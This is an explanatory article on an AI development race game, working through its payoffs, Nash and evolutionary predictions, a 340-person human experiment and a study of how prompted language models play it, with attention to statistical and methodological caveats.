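# How language models play AI development race games, and how far they can stand in for people

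## The race game and the question put to language models

In an AI development race game, each player represents a company building the same technology as its rivals. In every round, players choose between slow, safe development and fast, risky development, and whoever has made the most progress when the race ends wins a large prize. Researchers use the game to study the worry that a company that would rather be careful will cut corners because it expects its competitors to. Papers from 2026 report how paid volunteers and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) played the same version of the game, so their choices can be compared.

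### Where the game comes from

The race picture rests on the assumptions that the first developer of a very capable system gains far more than the second, and that precautions take time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model on these assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The fewer precautions that team takes, the higher the chance of disaster. In the model, enmity between teams raises the danger, adding teams usually raises it too, and the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

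In that model, each team chooses its level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces that single choice with a long series of choices, so that players can react to what a rival has just done. It found that in short races with a moderate risk of disaster, everyone would be better off if development were safe, but players who imitate whoever is doing well gradually shift to unsafe development.

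The volunteers and the language models played a version closely based on this second model. It keeps the two actions, Safe and Unsafe, and the rule that risk grows with the share of Unsafe choices. The race now ends at an unpredictable moment instead of after a set number of development steps. This version also removes the chance that a player is caught working unsafely and loses their benefit for the round.

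Most of the direct evidence comes from two preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han matched people in pairs online between June 2024 and July 2025; 340 of them completed the experiment. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues rebuilt the two-player game for language models and compared seven of them, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the human data.

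Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han co-wrote both papers, and Han is also the lead author of the 2019 model. This overlap is useful because people who designed the human experiment helped reproduce its rules, but it also means that the second paper is not an outside check on the first. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

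### The rules for two players

Both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Safe adds 1.0 to a player's progress and Unsafe adds 1.5. Each player also earns a stage payoff, an amount for that round alone, which depends on both choices:

| Own action | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

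These four numbers follow from a simple story about a market. In each round, the two companies share customers worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and a company that plays Safe pays 1 for precautions. If both play Safe, each takes 2 and keeps 1.0 after paying for precautions. If only one plays Unsafe, it moves at speed 1.5 against the other's 1.0 and gets three-fifths of the market, or 2.4. The Safe player gets the remaining 1.6 and keeps 0.6. If both play Unsafe, they split the market evenly and pay nothing, so each keeps 2.0.

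Unsafe therefore earns 1.4 more than Safe in that round, whatever the opponent does. These amounts are small compared with the prize of 100. A player who earned the maximum of 2.4 in each of nine rounds would collect 21.6.

A race lasts at least five rounds. After round five, and after every later round, there is a 20% chance that it ends, so the expected length is nine rounds. The instructions told participants to expect ten on average, an arithmetic slip that Fernández Domingos and Han report noticing only when analysing the data. The races averaged 9.56 rounds. Players don't know which round will be the last, so they cannot time a final push. Between rounds they see both sides' last actions, progress, accumulated earnings and accumulated risk.

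When the race ends, the player with more progress receives the prize of 100. If progress is exactly equal, each player receives 50. Then comes the setback, the random loss that gives Unsafe its cost:

setback probability = risk cap × (number of Unsafe choices ÷ number of rounds)

The risk cap is the risk a winner faces after playing Unsafe in every round. It is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition, and stays the same throughout a race. A winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds faces half the cap, and one who never played Unsafe faces no risk.

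Only a winner or tied winner faces the draw. A player who suffers a setback loses the prize and all its stage payoffs. A player who finishes behind keeps its stage payoffs no matter how often it played Unsafe, but does not receive the prize if the winner has a setback.

### A five-round race at a 60% cap

Suppose player A always plays Safe, player B plays Unsafe only in round three, and the race ends at the first opportunity.

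| Round | A's action | B's action | A's stage payoff | B's stage payoff | A's progress | B's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

B finishes ahead by 5.5 to 5.0 and takes the whole prize of 100. With its stage payoffs of 6.4, it has 106.4 that it could lose in a setback. B played Unsafe in one of five rounds, so its setback probability is 60% × 1/5, or 12%, and its expected earnings are 88% of 106.4, about 93.6. A keeps 4.6.

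If B had also played Safe in round three, the two would have tied and each would have received 55 points at no risk. B's one Unsafe choice raised its expected payoff by almost 39 points and lowered A's payoff by just over 50. Almost all of this difference comes from B's half-step lead rather than the stage payoffs, because the leader takes the whole prize whether the lead is half a step or five steps.

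For the same reason, more Unsafe play is not necessarily better. If B had played Unsafe in all five rounds against the same opponent, it would have won by 7.5 to 5.0 with 112 at stake, but a 60% probability of a setback would have reduced its expected earnings to 44.8. The four extra Unsafe choices would only have widened a lead that was already enough to win. The risk cap also makes little difference to a player who needs only one Unsafe choice. B's expected earnings would be about 104 at a 10% cap and still about 87 at a 90% cap.

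All of that assumes A does not respond. If A also chooses Unsafe in round four, the players tie at 5.5. Each then has 56 at stake and a 12% setback probability, for an expected 49.3, and both are worse off than if neither had made its Unsafe choice. A player's best choice therefore depends on how it expects the other to respond, and the game-theoretic predictions for each risk cap must account for this over races of uncertain length.

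### How a language model plays

A language model reads and writes text, so an experimenter has to turn the race into a written question and the reply back into a move. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) gives an early example of the usual procedure. The experimenters wrote out the payoff table as rules in plain language, added the history of play so far, and asked for the next choice. The model answered with a single token (a word or piece of a word). The experimenters then added both players' answers and scores to the history and asked again, for ten rounds in total.

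Later studies vary the wording more than the procedure. In one repeated game in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the prompt makes the model the chief executive of a firm who regularly meets a counterpart from another firm. Before each meeting, the model must pick strategy "A" or "B" to earn the most points in total. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) requires the model to reply with one of two letters. The program discards any other reply and repeats the prompt until it gets a valid letter, then calculates the payoffs itself. The model's "memory" is a list of sentences in the prompt, one for each earlier round, giving both choices and the payoff.

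Pham and colleagues run the AI race in much the same way. Before each decision, the model receives a prompt with the round number, the risk cap, the current state of the race and, from round two on, both players' last actions. It replies with an action in a required format. The program collects both replies before revealing either, so the choices are simultaneous. It then adds up progress, looks up the stage payoffs, decides whether the race ends, awards the prize and draws the setback. If a reply is unreadable, the program substitutes a fallback action, and the researchers mark the whole race as contaminated because one wrong action changes every later state.

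Having a program do the scoring prevents a model's bad arithmetic from corrupting the game, but it also lets a model finish an orderly race without understanding it. The record of moves would not show whether the model had worked out that it was half a step behind, or how a 12% setback probability affected its expected earnings.

The language-model races differed from the human experiment in two more ways. The volunteers played for money, at a rate that made the prize worth £2, while the models played for points with no cash value. In the two-player language-model races, each model played against itself, while the volunteers played against other people. Neither study had a person play against a model.

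### Three questions

The comparison can serve several purposes, which need different evidence. The simplest is to describe how language models play. This requires no human players, only enough races to estimate a model's Unsafe rate (the share of its decisions that are Unsafe) and to see whether the model responds to the risk cap, its opponent's last move or falling behind. The description may matter even if models are nothing like people, because a model might one day make these decisions itself.

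Finding out whether models play more narrowly or more extremely than people requires a human sample and more than a comparison of averages. A group has an Unsafe rate of 50% if everyone plays Unsafe half the time, but also if half the members always play Safe and the other half always play Unsafe. The first group is narrow but not extreme, while the second is extreme but not narrow in the same sense, because it contains two opposite ways of playing. GPT-5.4-nano, one of the models that Pham and colleagues tested, comes within two percentage points of the human Unsafe rate over the first five rounds, but this is very weak evidence that its races look like human races. The claim in their title that humans are more diverse is about the spread of play, not its average.

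Showing that a model can replace people is much harder. A researcher who wants to know how people would react to a new rule, such as a fine for Unsafe play, might ask a model instead of recruiting participants. This would be useful when there are no human data yet, but then nobody can check the model's answers against them. Reproducing the results of a past experiment with people would be encouraging, but it would not establish that the model will get the next experiment right. Pham and colleagues use the human data as a reference for comparison and say that they do not treat model output as a replacement for human participants.

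### What the game leaves out

The most important omission is harm to others. An Unsafe player takes market share, and perhaps the prize, from its rival, but an accident harms only the player who caused it. The disaster that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, by contrast, is equally bad for every team. Fernández Domingos and Han made the risk private to isolate individual incentives, and they list the absence of wider harm among the study's limitations.

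The game also has no regulation. The model of Han and colleagues had a simple form of it in the chance of discovery, but without that chance there are no inspectors, fines or safety standards to deter a player from choosing Unsafe. The players cannot communicate, so they cannot promise restraint or agree to slow down together, and they can signal their intentions only through their moves. Both advance at the same known speeds, so the game does not cover the case where one laboratory is simply better than the other. The volunteers' instructions described two companies competing for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI.

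These gaps limit what an Unsafe rate can mean. A person or model that plays Unsafe in this game has gambled its own winnings, under rules that permit it and with no bystanders to hurt. The rate therefore doesn't show a willingness to endanger the public, and a low one doesn't prove that a model is safe. Pham and colleagues warn against treating the two labels as measures of a model's general safety.

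## Working out what game theory predicts

In every round of the race, a player earns 1.4 more by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, whatever the opponent does, which makes Unsafe the dominant action. Two Unsafe players earn 2.0 each in a round, while two Safe players earn 1.0 each. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that this ordering of payoffs belongs to a game called Deadlock, in which both players do better if both choose the dominant action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both do worse. The dilemma in the race comes from the prize and the setback, which occur only when the race ends.

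### Playing the same way in every round

Always Safe and Always Unsafe are the easiest strategies to compare. The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length of a race, assuming a setback removes everything. For these two strategies, the nine-round figure is also the exact average over all possible race lengths.

| Own strategy | Opponent | Calculation | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
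|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 50 + 9 × 1.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | (100 + 9 × 2.4) × (1 − cap) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | (50 + 9 × 2.0) × (1 − cap) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 9 × 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Two players who both choose Always Unsafe do better than a Safe pair only if the cap is below 13.2%, the point at which 68 × (1 − cap) equals 59. Mutual Unsafe play is therefore slightly better for both players in the 10% condition. In the 60% condition, it gives each player less than half of what a Safe pair would get.

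In the earlier model by Han and colleagues, the corresponding threshold was 33% for the same speed advantage, in races where the prize outweighs everything else. Two Unsafe players in that model reach the prize sooner, so both earn more per round. In the experiment, faster progress does not end the race sooner. If both players speed up, neither gets ahead, and they gain only the saved cost of precautions.

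A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can earn more by switching while the other keeps the same strategy. If only these two strategies are available, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose Always Safe at any cap above about 51.5%, and for both to choose Always Unsafe at any cap below about 92.1%. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria at caps of 60% and 90%. Even at a 90% cap, a player whose opponent plays Always Unsafe earns 6.8 by doing the same and 5.4 by playing Always Safe.

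### Why unconditional safety fails

Even at a 90% cap, a rival needs only one Unsafe move to beat an Always Safe player, as in the five-round example. Over nine rounds, the rival then has 110.4 at stake and a 10% chance of a setback, so it expects to earn about 99.4, while the Always Safe player finishes with 8.6. The figures above make a high cap look more protective than this because they show a rival that always plays Unsafe, which earns only 12.2 against Always Safe at the same cap.

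Averaged over all race lengths, the single Unsafe move yields slightly less, about 97.5, because in a short race one move is a larger share of the total. This is still far above the 59 that mutual safety yields, so Always Safe is not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three caps once a rival can play Unsafe once and then return to Safe.

### What copying the opponent changes

A player can protect itself by responding to its opponent's actions. The four-strategy model adds two strategies that copy the opponent's previous action from round two on. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe. Both are versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that researchers often find people using in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas.

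When a Conditionally Antisocial Safe player meets a Conditionally Safe one, the first plays Unsafe in round one and the second plays Safe. Each then copies the other's last action, so they swap actions every round. If the race ends after an odd number of rounds, the player who started Unsafe is half a step ahead and takes the whole prize; after an even number, they tie. At a 90% cap, the player who started Unsafe has an expected payoff of 57.2 in a nine-round race but 35.8 in a ten-round race.

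A nine-round calculation is therefore misleading, and the payoff has to be averaged over race lengths. The chance that a race ends on an odd round is 5/9. Weighted by the probability of each length, the payoff for opening with Unsafe against a Conditionally Safe player is about 86.8 at a 10% cap, 61.6 at 60% and 46.6 at 90%. Mutual safety yields 59, so opening with Unsafe is much better at 10%, slightly better at 60% and worse at 90%. The two are equal at a cap of about 65%.

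The next table gives the average earnings of the strategy in each row against the strategy in each column, first at a 60% cap and then at 90%. It gives a single number where the cap makes no difference.

| Own strategy | Always Safe | Always Unsafe | Conditionally Safe | Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 | 59.0 | 8.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 / 12.2 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
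| Conditionally Safe | 59.0 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 26.6 / 22.4 |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 101.8 / 97.5 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

At the 90% cap, the best reply to Always Unsafe is Conditionally Safe, which earns 16.6 without ever winning. It plays Safe in round one and Unsafe from then on, so it stays half a step behind for the whole race. It collects 2.0 in almost every round, and only the winner risks a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han find that Conditionally Safe is the only one of the four strategies that forms an equilibrium with itself at this cap.

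With the cap at 10% or 60%, they find that the equilibria consist of Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe, in any combination. Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe and then copies the opponent, so every pairing of these strategies produces the same race, with both players choosing Unsafe throughout. At 60%, the margin is small: against a Conditionally Antisocial Safe opponent, playing the same strategy earns 27.2, while switching to Conditionally Safe earns 26.6. By the same calculation, the equilibrium between two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players disappears at a cap of about 61%.

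### What a setback costs after a tie

The payoffs above assume that a tied player who suffers a setback loses everything, but the human study's supplement is inconsistent about this. Where Fernández Domingos and Han define the prize and the risk, they apply the risk after a tie only to the player's half of the prize. In their payoff formulas, a page later, they apply it to all earnings. They told participants that the "race winner(s)" could suffer a setback and lose all earnings, which matches the formulas. Pham and colleagues also programmed the game so that a tied winner can lose everything.

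The difference matters most when both players always play Unsafe, because their races always end in a tie. If only the half prize is at risk, each earns 68 − 50 × cap instead of 68 × (1 − cap):

| What a tied player can lose | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earnings | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| The half prize only | 63.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 |

With the milder rule, the cap at which mutual safety becomes better than mutual Unsafe play rises from about 13% to 18%. The change matters more at 90%, where switching to Conditionally Safe against an Always Unsafe opponent still earns 16.6, but continuing to play Unsafe now earns 23.0. Mutual Unsafe play would then remain an equilibrium alongside mutual conditional safety, and game theory alone could not predict which would occur.

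The published list of equilibria contains only Conditionally Safe at 90%, which fits the harsher rule. The passage about the half prize therefore seems to misdescribe the rule that produced the results. Anyone who rebuilds the game should still confirm which rule applies before comparing results, since it determines whether a high cap excludes an all-Unsafe outcome.

### From a payoff table to a population

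An equilibrium is a resting point, but finding one doesn't show how players would get there, or which of several they would reach. Fernández Domingos and Han address this with an evolutionary model, in which strategies spread because players copy those who earn more. The model works in five steps.

1. **Fill in the payoff table.** Every strategy plays every other, and itself, over races of random length. The authors used formulas for pairs that never react and averaged 10,000 simulated races for each pairing that involves a copying strategy.
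2. **Create a population.** Each of 100 imaginary players has one of the four strategies. A player's success is its average payoff against the rest of the population, so it depends on which strategies are common at the time.
3. **Let players imitate.** A player with strategy B compares itself with a player who uses strategy A, and switches to A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(payoff of A − payoff of B))). The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 2, an advantage of a single point already produces a switch 88% of the time.
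4. **Add mutation.** Occasionally a player ignores payoffs and picks a strategy at random. This keeps the population from getting stuck and brings back strategies that had died out.
5. **Find the long-run distribution.** Repeating these steps moves the population from one mixture of strategies to another. The stationary distribution gives the share of time it spends in each mixture in the long run. From that and the payoff table's races, the modellers calculate an average Unsafe rate.

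Earlier race models, including *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), simplify the last two steps by assuming mutation is so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then nearly always has a single strategy, and the distribution is the share of time it spends with each one. With this method, Han and colleagues found that imitation favours Unsafe development up to a risk of about 78% in short races. Their model did not include a copying strategy that starts with Unsafe.

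For the four-strategy model, the main reference setting is a selection strength of 2 and a mutation rate of 0.02. Pham and colleagues reconstructed the model and report these predictions:

| Risk cap | Most common strategy | Predicted Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98.0% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 1.9% |

The change of strategy between caps of 10% and 60% barely affects the Unsafe rate, since both strategies lead to constant Unsafe play once they are common. They differ in how well they do against the occasional mutant. At a 10% cap, Always Unsafe earns 106.6 against a Conditionally Safe mutant, while Conditionally Antisocial Safe earns only 86.8. At 60%, Always Unsafe earns 47.4 and Conditionally Antisocial Safe earns 61.6, and the gap is larger against an Always Safe mutant. If both kinds of mutant are equally common,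 Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts to earn more than Always Unsafe at a cap of about 22%, close to the 20% at which Fernández Domingos and Han see the switch in their model.

They place the other switch, to Conditionally Safe, at about 60%, which is also the cap in one of the experimental conditions. The prediction there is 98.0% Unsafe play, but a slightly higher cap would produce almost none. It would therefore be unwise to read much into which side of the switch a group of players falls on.

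### Adding enough noise to resemble people

From round two on, human participants' average Unsafe rates were 64%, 56% and 56% at the three caps, with no such sharp drop. To get closer to this pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han set the mutation rate to 0.05 and found that a selection strength of 0.01 then gave the best fit.

At that strength, payoffs influence each decision to imitate much less. Mutual safety at a 60% cap earns about 32 points more than mutual Unsafe play, but a player comparing the two payoffs would switch to the better strategy only 58% of the time. The population no longer settles on one strategy. The fitted model reproduces the broad pattern of the human results, with a small difference between the two higher caps and a larger one between them and the lowest cap.

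This is modest evidence that people used anything like the four strategies. There are only three numbers to match, one median Unsafe rate for each cap. Noise also moves the predicted Unsafe rates towards 50%, which is not far from what people did. With no selection at all, Safe and Unsafe strategies would be equally common and the predicted rate would be 50% at every cap.

The authors also chose the strategies after seeing the data. Their original predictions had not matched what participants did, since many opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent. The authors therefore added Conditionally Antisocial Safe to the model, and the updated model led them to add the 10% condition. The fit shows that a simple model can account for the results, but not that it successfully predicted them.

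### A yardstick for prompted play

The reference predictions show what would happen if strategies spread according to their earnings, so an experimenter can see how far a language model's play is from that. They do not forecast what a model will do when prompted. Pham and colleagues use them only as a qualitative benchmark, because races between copies of a prompted model are not samples from an evolving population. A model's choice in their experiment depends on its training and the wording of the prompt, not on copying richer neighbours over many generations.

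A mismatch can therefore have more than one explanation. Pham and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which never played Unsafe at any cap under one wording of the game. They call this "a boundary rather than a failed equilibrium test". They also cite an earlier study in which language models' cooperation sometimes moved in the opposite direction from an evolutionary benchmark as payoff sizes changed.

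The prediction depends on which strategies the modeller allows. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, warn that hand-picking strategies can distort the results of evolutionary models. In their example, a model of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with only unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit-for-tat overestimates how much cooperation evolves. They recommend checking the result against all strategies of the same complexity. In the race, a player who responds only to the opponent's last action has eight possible strategies, because there are two options each for the opening move, the reply to Safe and the reply to Unsafe. The four-strategy model includes half of them.

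Even all eight strategies would not include one that counts rounds. Suppose that at a 90% cap, a player facing a Conditionally Safe opponent plays Unsafe only in round five, the first round that can be the last. One time in five, the race ends there and the player wins outright, with 106.4 at stake and an 18% risk of losing it. Otherwise the opponent copies the move in round six and the race ends in a tie. Averaged over all race lengths, the player earns about 61.3, more than the 59 earned when both players always play Safe. Conditionally Safe is therefore the equilibrium at 90% only among the four strategies in the game-theoretic model, and a language model that plays Unsafe late in the race is not necessarily reasoning badly.

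Self-play also makes it harder to match language models to the four strategies. Two Always Safe players produce exactly the same race as two Conditionally Safe players, and two Always Unsafe players produce the same race as two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players. If both copies of a model play Safe throughout, finding out whether the model would have responded to an Unsafe move requires an opponent that makes one.

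## Choosing the human data to compare with

All the human data for this version of the game come from one experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Each race paired two different people, so many participants had to respond to an Unsafe move that they had not made themselves. The data are detailed enough for a close comparison with language models, but the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is one of its weakest.

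The experiment grew out of a project that began in May 2023. According to the project's public description, Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, researchers had used paid experiments to study climate risk and social dilemmas but never AI risks. The project's aims included testing penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. The published experiment tested none of these, so it offers no data on how people would race under regulation.

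### Who took part

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A session lasted about 20 minutes and paid a fixed £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, which depended on a short gambling task and the race. Every 100 points were worth £2, so choosing Unsafe instead of Safe in one round earned less than 3 pence extra.

Participants had five attempts to pass a comprehension test before the race, and 27 people failed. They also had two minutes for each decision. 87 people timed out in some part of the session other than the race, and another ten belonged to five pairs in which one player timed out during the race. Four more people left before the first task, and three never found an opponent. The remaining 340 people completed the experiment.

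| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Nov 2024 to July 2025 | June to July 2024 | Aug to Oct 2024 | June 2024 to July 2025 |
| Recruited | 147 | 128 | 196 | 471 |
| Failed the comprehension test | 7 | 4 | 16 | 27 |
| Timed out outside the race | 39 | 15 | 33 | 87 |
| Completed | 97 | 104 | 139 | 340 |
| South Africans in the analysed sample | 69% | 23% | 43% | 44% |

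The three conditions ran one after another, so participants were not randomly assigned to a risk cap, and the groups differ in more than the cap. South Africans made up more than two-thirds of the 10% group but less than a quarter of the 60% group. About a third of the people recruited for the 10% condition did not finish, compared with about a fifth for the 60% condition. Age and sex were more even. The average age was between 27 and 29 in every condition, and the analysed sample had 168 women and 168 men.

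### Unsafe rates at the three caps

From round two on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at the 10% cap, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered (publicly recorded) their prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. Participants instead played Unsafe 0.6 percentage points more often at 90%, a difference that random variation could easily have produced (p = 0.84).

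A rough calculation from the published effect size suggests that the effects of the two caps could still differ by up to about six percentage points in either direction. The data rule out anything like the sharp drop that the four-strategy model predicts at its reference setting.

The 10% condition, which was added later, has an Unsafe rate about eight percentage points higher than the other two conditions. Both differences are narrowly significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.049 each). One figure caption in the paper has the direction reversed, with Unsafe play higher at the two upper caps.

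Even these differences are uncertain, because the tests for them treat each participant as an independent observation, although two people in the same race influence each other. When the analysis accounts for the pairing and controls for age, sex, nationality and risk preference, neither higher cap differs significantly from the 10% cap. The experiment therefore did not establish a clear human response to the cap, so researchers shouldn't expect a language model to reproduce one.

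### The six gambles

Before the race, participants completed the Eckel–Grossman task, a standard way of measuring how much risk people will accept. They chose one of six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs in points:

| Gamble | Lower payoff | Higher payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 44 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 36 |
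| 6 | 2 | 70 | 36 |

Gamble 1 pays 56 pence for certain. Each step from there to gamble 5 raises both the risk and the average earnings, while gamble 6 raises only the risk. The method needs very little arithmetic, which *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* lists as an advantage. Participants learned the result of their gamble only at the end of the session, so it could not affect how they raced.

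People's choice of gamble did not predict how often they played Unsafe. The coefficient for risk preference was close to zero in all six versions of the paper's main regression, and if anything, people who chose riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less. Pham and colleagues found the same in the public data, with a correlation of −0.015 across 341 participants. Average Unsafe rates stayed between 49% and 62% for every gamble.

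A single choice between gambles is a noisy measure of risk preference, which is one reason for caution. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 people. It estimated the average reliability of behavioural tasks at 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences and the rest is random error. The estimate was 0.61 for questions that ask people how willing they are to take risks.

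Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, give the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the gamble choice has a reliability of 0.25 and the Unsafe rate has no measurement error, the observed correlation is half the true one. With 341 people, the 95% confidence interval around −0.015 runs from about −0.12 to 0.09. Doubling those limits gives a range of about −0.24 to 0.18 for the true correlation. A strong link between risk preference and Unsafe play is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

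Different tasks may also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues cite correlations of only 0.16 to 0.17 between the Eckel–Grossman task and another common gambling task, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that poor reliability explained very little of the disagreement between measures. The experiment shows that people's one choice in the Eckel–Grossman task does not predict how they race, but their attitudes to risk may still matter.

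### What went with an Unsafe choice

With neither preregistered prediction supported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice change with one variable while the others stay fixed. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions from round two on, by 338 people in 172 pairs. Its fullest version gives three main results:

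- **The opponent's last action** has a coefficient of 0.607. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both sides played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent would raise it to about 65%.
- **Race position** has a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of progress ahead. A player who was half a step behind, again after both sides played Safe, would go from 50% to about 54%.
- **The first-round choice** has a coefficient of 0.217. Opening with Unsafe goes with a rise from 50% to about 55% in later rounds.

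The paper describes all of these as exploratory, because the analysis was chosen after the preregistered predictions had failed. It also warns that the coefficients do not show cause and effect. An opponent who has just played Unsafe may be reacting to something the player did three rounds earlier, and that earlier history may also affect what the player does next.

### How firm the patterns are

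The analysis was published in several versions, which give different results. The last column below comes from the preregistered mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each pair its own underlying tendency to play Unsafe.

| Predictor | Main regression, without first-round choice | Main regression, with first-round choice | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last action | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
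| Race position | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player's own last action | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| First-round choice | not included | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | not included |

The opponent's last action is the most consistent of the three findings. Its coefficient is positive in every version but falls by more than half in the mixed-effects model. This may be because some pairs play Unsafe more often than others. In those pairs, a player's Unsafe choice often follows an opponent's Unsafe move, even if neither player is responding to the other. The main regression can count part of this shared tendency as a response, while the mixed-effects model is meant to separate the two. The analyses also control for different things, so differences between pairs may not explain the whole change.

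The mixed-effects model also differs from the main regression on a player's own last action, which has no clear effect in the main regression but is the strongest predictor here, with a negative sign. For a participant who chose the safest gamble, in an average pair with both sides level, the model puts the chance of playing Unsafe at about 64% if both had just played Safe, but 49% if only the participant had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han present this result as agreeing with their main regression, but it does not. They preregistered the mixed-effects model to test risk preference, so it isn't a confirmatory test of the other predictors.

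The evidence on race position is weaker still. The coefficient is significant only if the regression includes the first-round choice, and then only narrowly. It also describes just one situation, in which both players have just played Safe. To find the effect in the other three situations, the published interaction terms have to be added to it:

| Player's last action | Opponent's last action | Coefficient for each step ahead |
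|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 |

After their own Safe move, players who are behind are more likely to play Unsafe, as the paper's title suggests. After their own Unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, with players further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Only the first of the four figures has a published p-value, so the others may be little more than noise. If the regression leaves out the interactions, the coefficient for position is slightly positive (0.065 or 0.106), which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves put players ahead.

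None of the versions explains much of what people did. The pseudo R², a measure of how much better a regression fits than one with no predictors, is at most 0.04. According to the paper, this measure runs low for individual yes-or-no choices, and 0.2 to 0.4 already counts as an excellent fit, but 0.04 is small even by that standard. A language model could match all the human coefficients and still play very differently from people, because the regression leaves most of the variation in human choices unexplained.

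### What to require of a human benchmark

The first requirement is that people and models play by the same rules, including what a tied player loses in a setback. The human instructions also mistakenly gave the average race length as ten rounds instead of nine. Telling a language model nine would correct the mistake but give the model different information from the people it is being compared with. The researcher should report which number the model was given.

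The model also needs the same information during the race as the human participants had, in the same words. A prompt that leaves out the accumulated risk, or replaces the words SAFE and UNSAFE that participants saw on screen, gives the model a different task. Some differences are harder to remove. Everyone in the human sample had passed a comprehension test and chosen a gamble before the race began, and they were playing for real money.

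The comparison needs round-by-round data, because averages cannot show who moved first or how the other player replied. The data that Fernández Domingos and Han prepared for public release have one row for each participant in each round, so other researchers can rebuild every race and calculate their own measures. Any test of those measures should treat the pair as the independent unit, because the 2,888 decisions come from only 172 pairs and each choice could influence later ones.

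After the race, participants explained in their own words why they had chosen Safe or Unsafe and whether their opponent had influenced them. The public data exclude these answers to protect privacy, so other researchers cannot compare them with the reasons a language model gives. The data also list nationality only as South Africa, Poland or other, which limits how far a researcher can correct for the uneven groups.

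Before using the data, Pham and colleagues refitted the version of the regression that includes the first-round choice. They obtained coefficients of 0.606 for the opponent's last action, −0.295 for race position, 0.217 for the first-round choice and −0.195 for the player's own last action. All four are within 0.002 of the published values, which is good evidence that they had read the files correctly and built the variables the same way. It does not replicate the findings, because both analyses used the same data.

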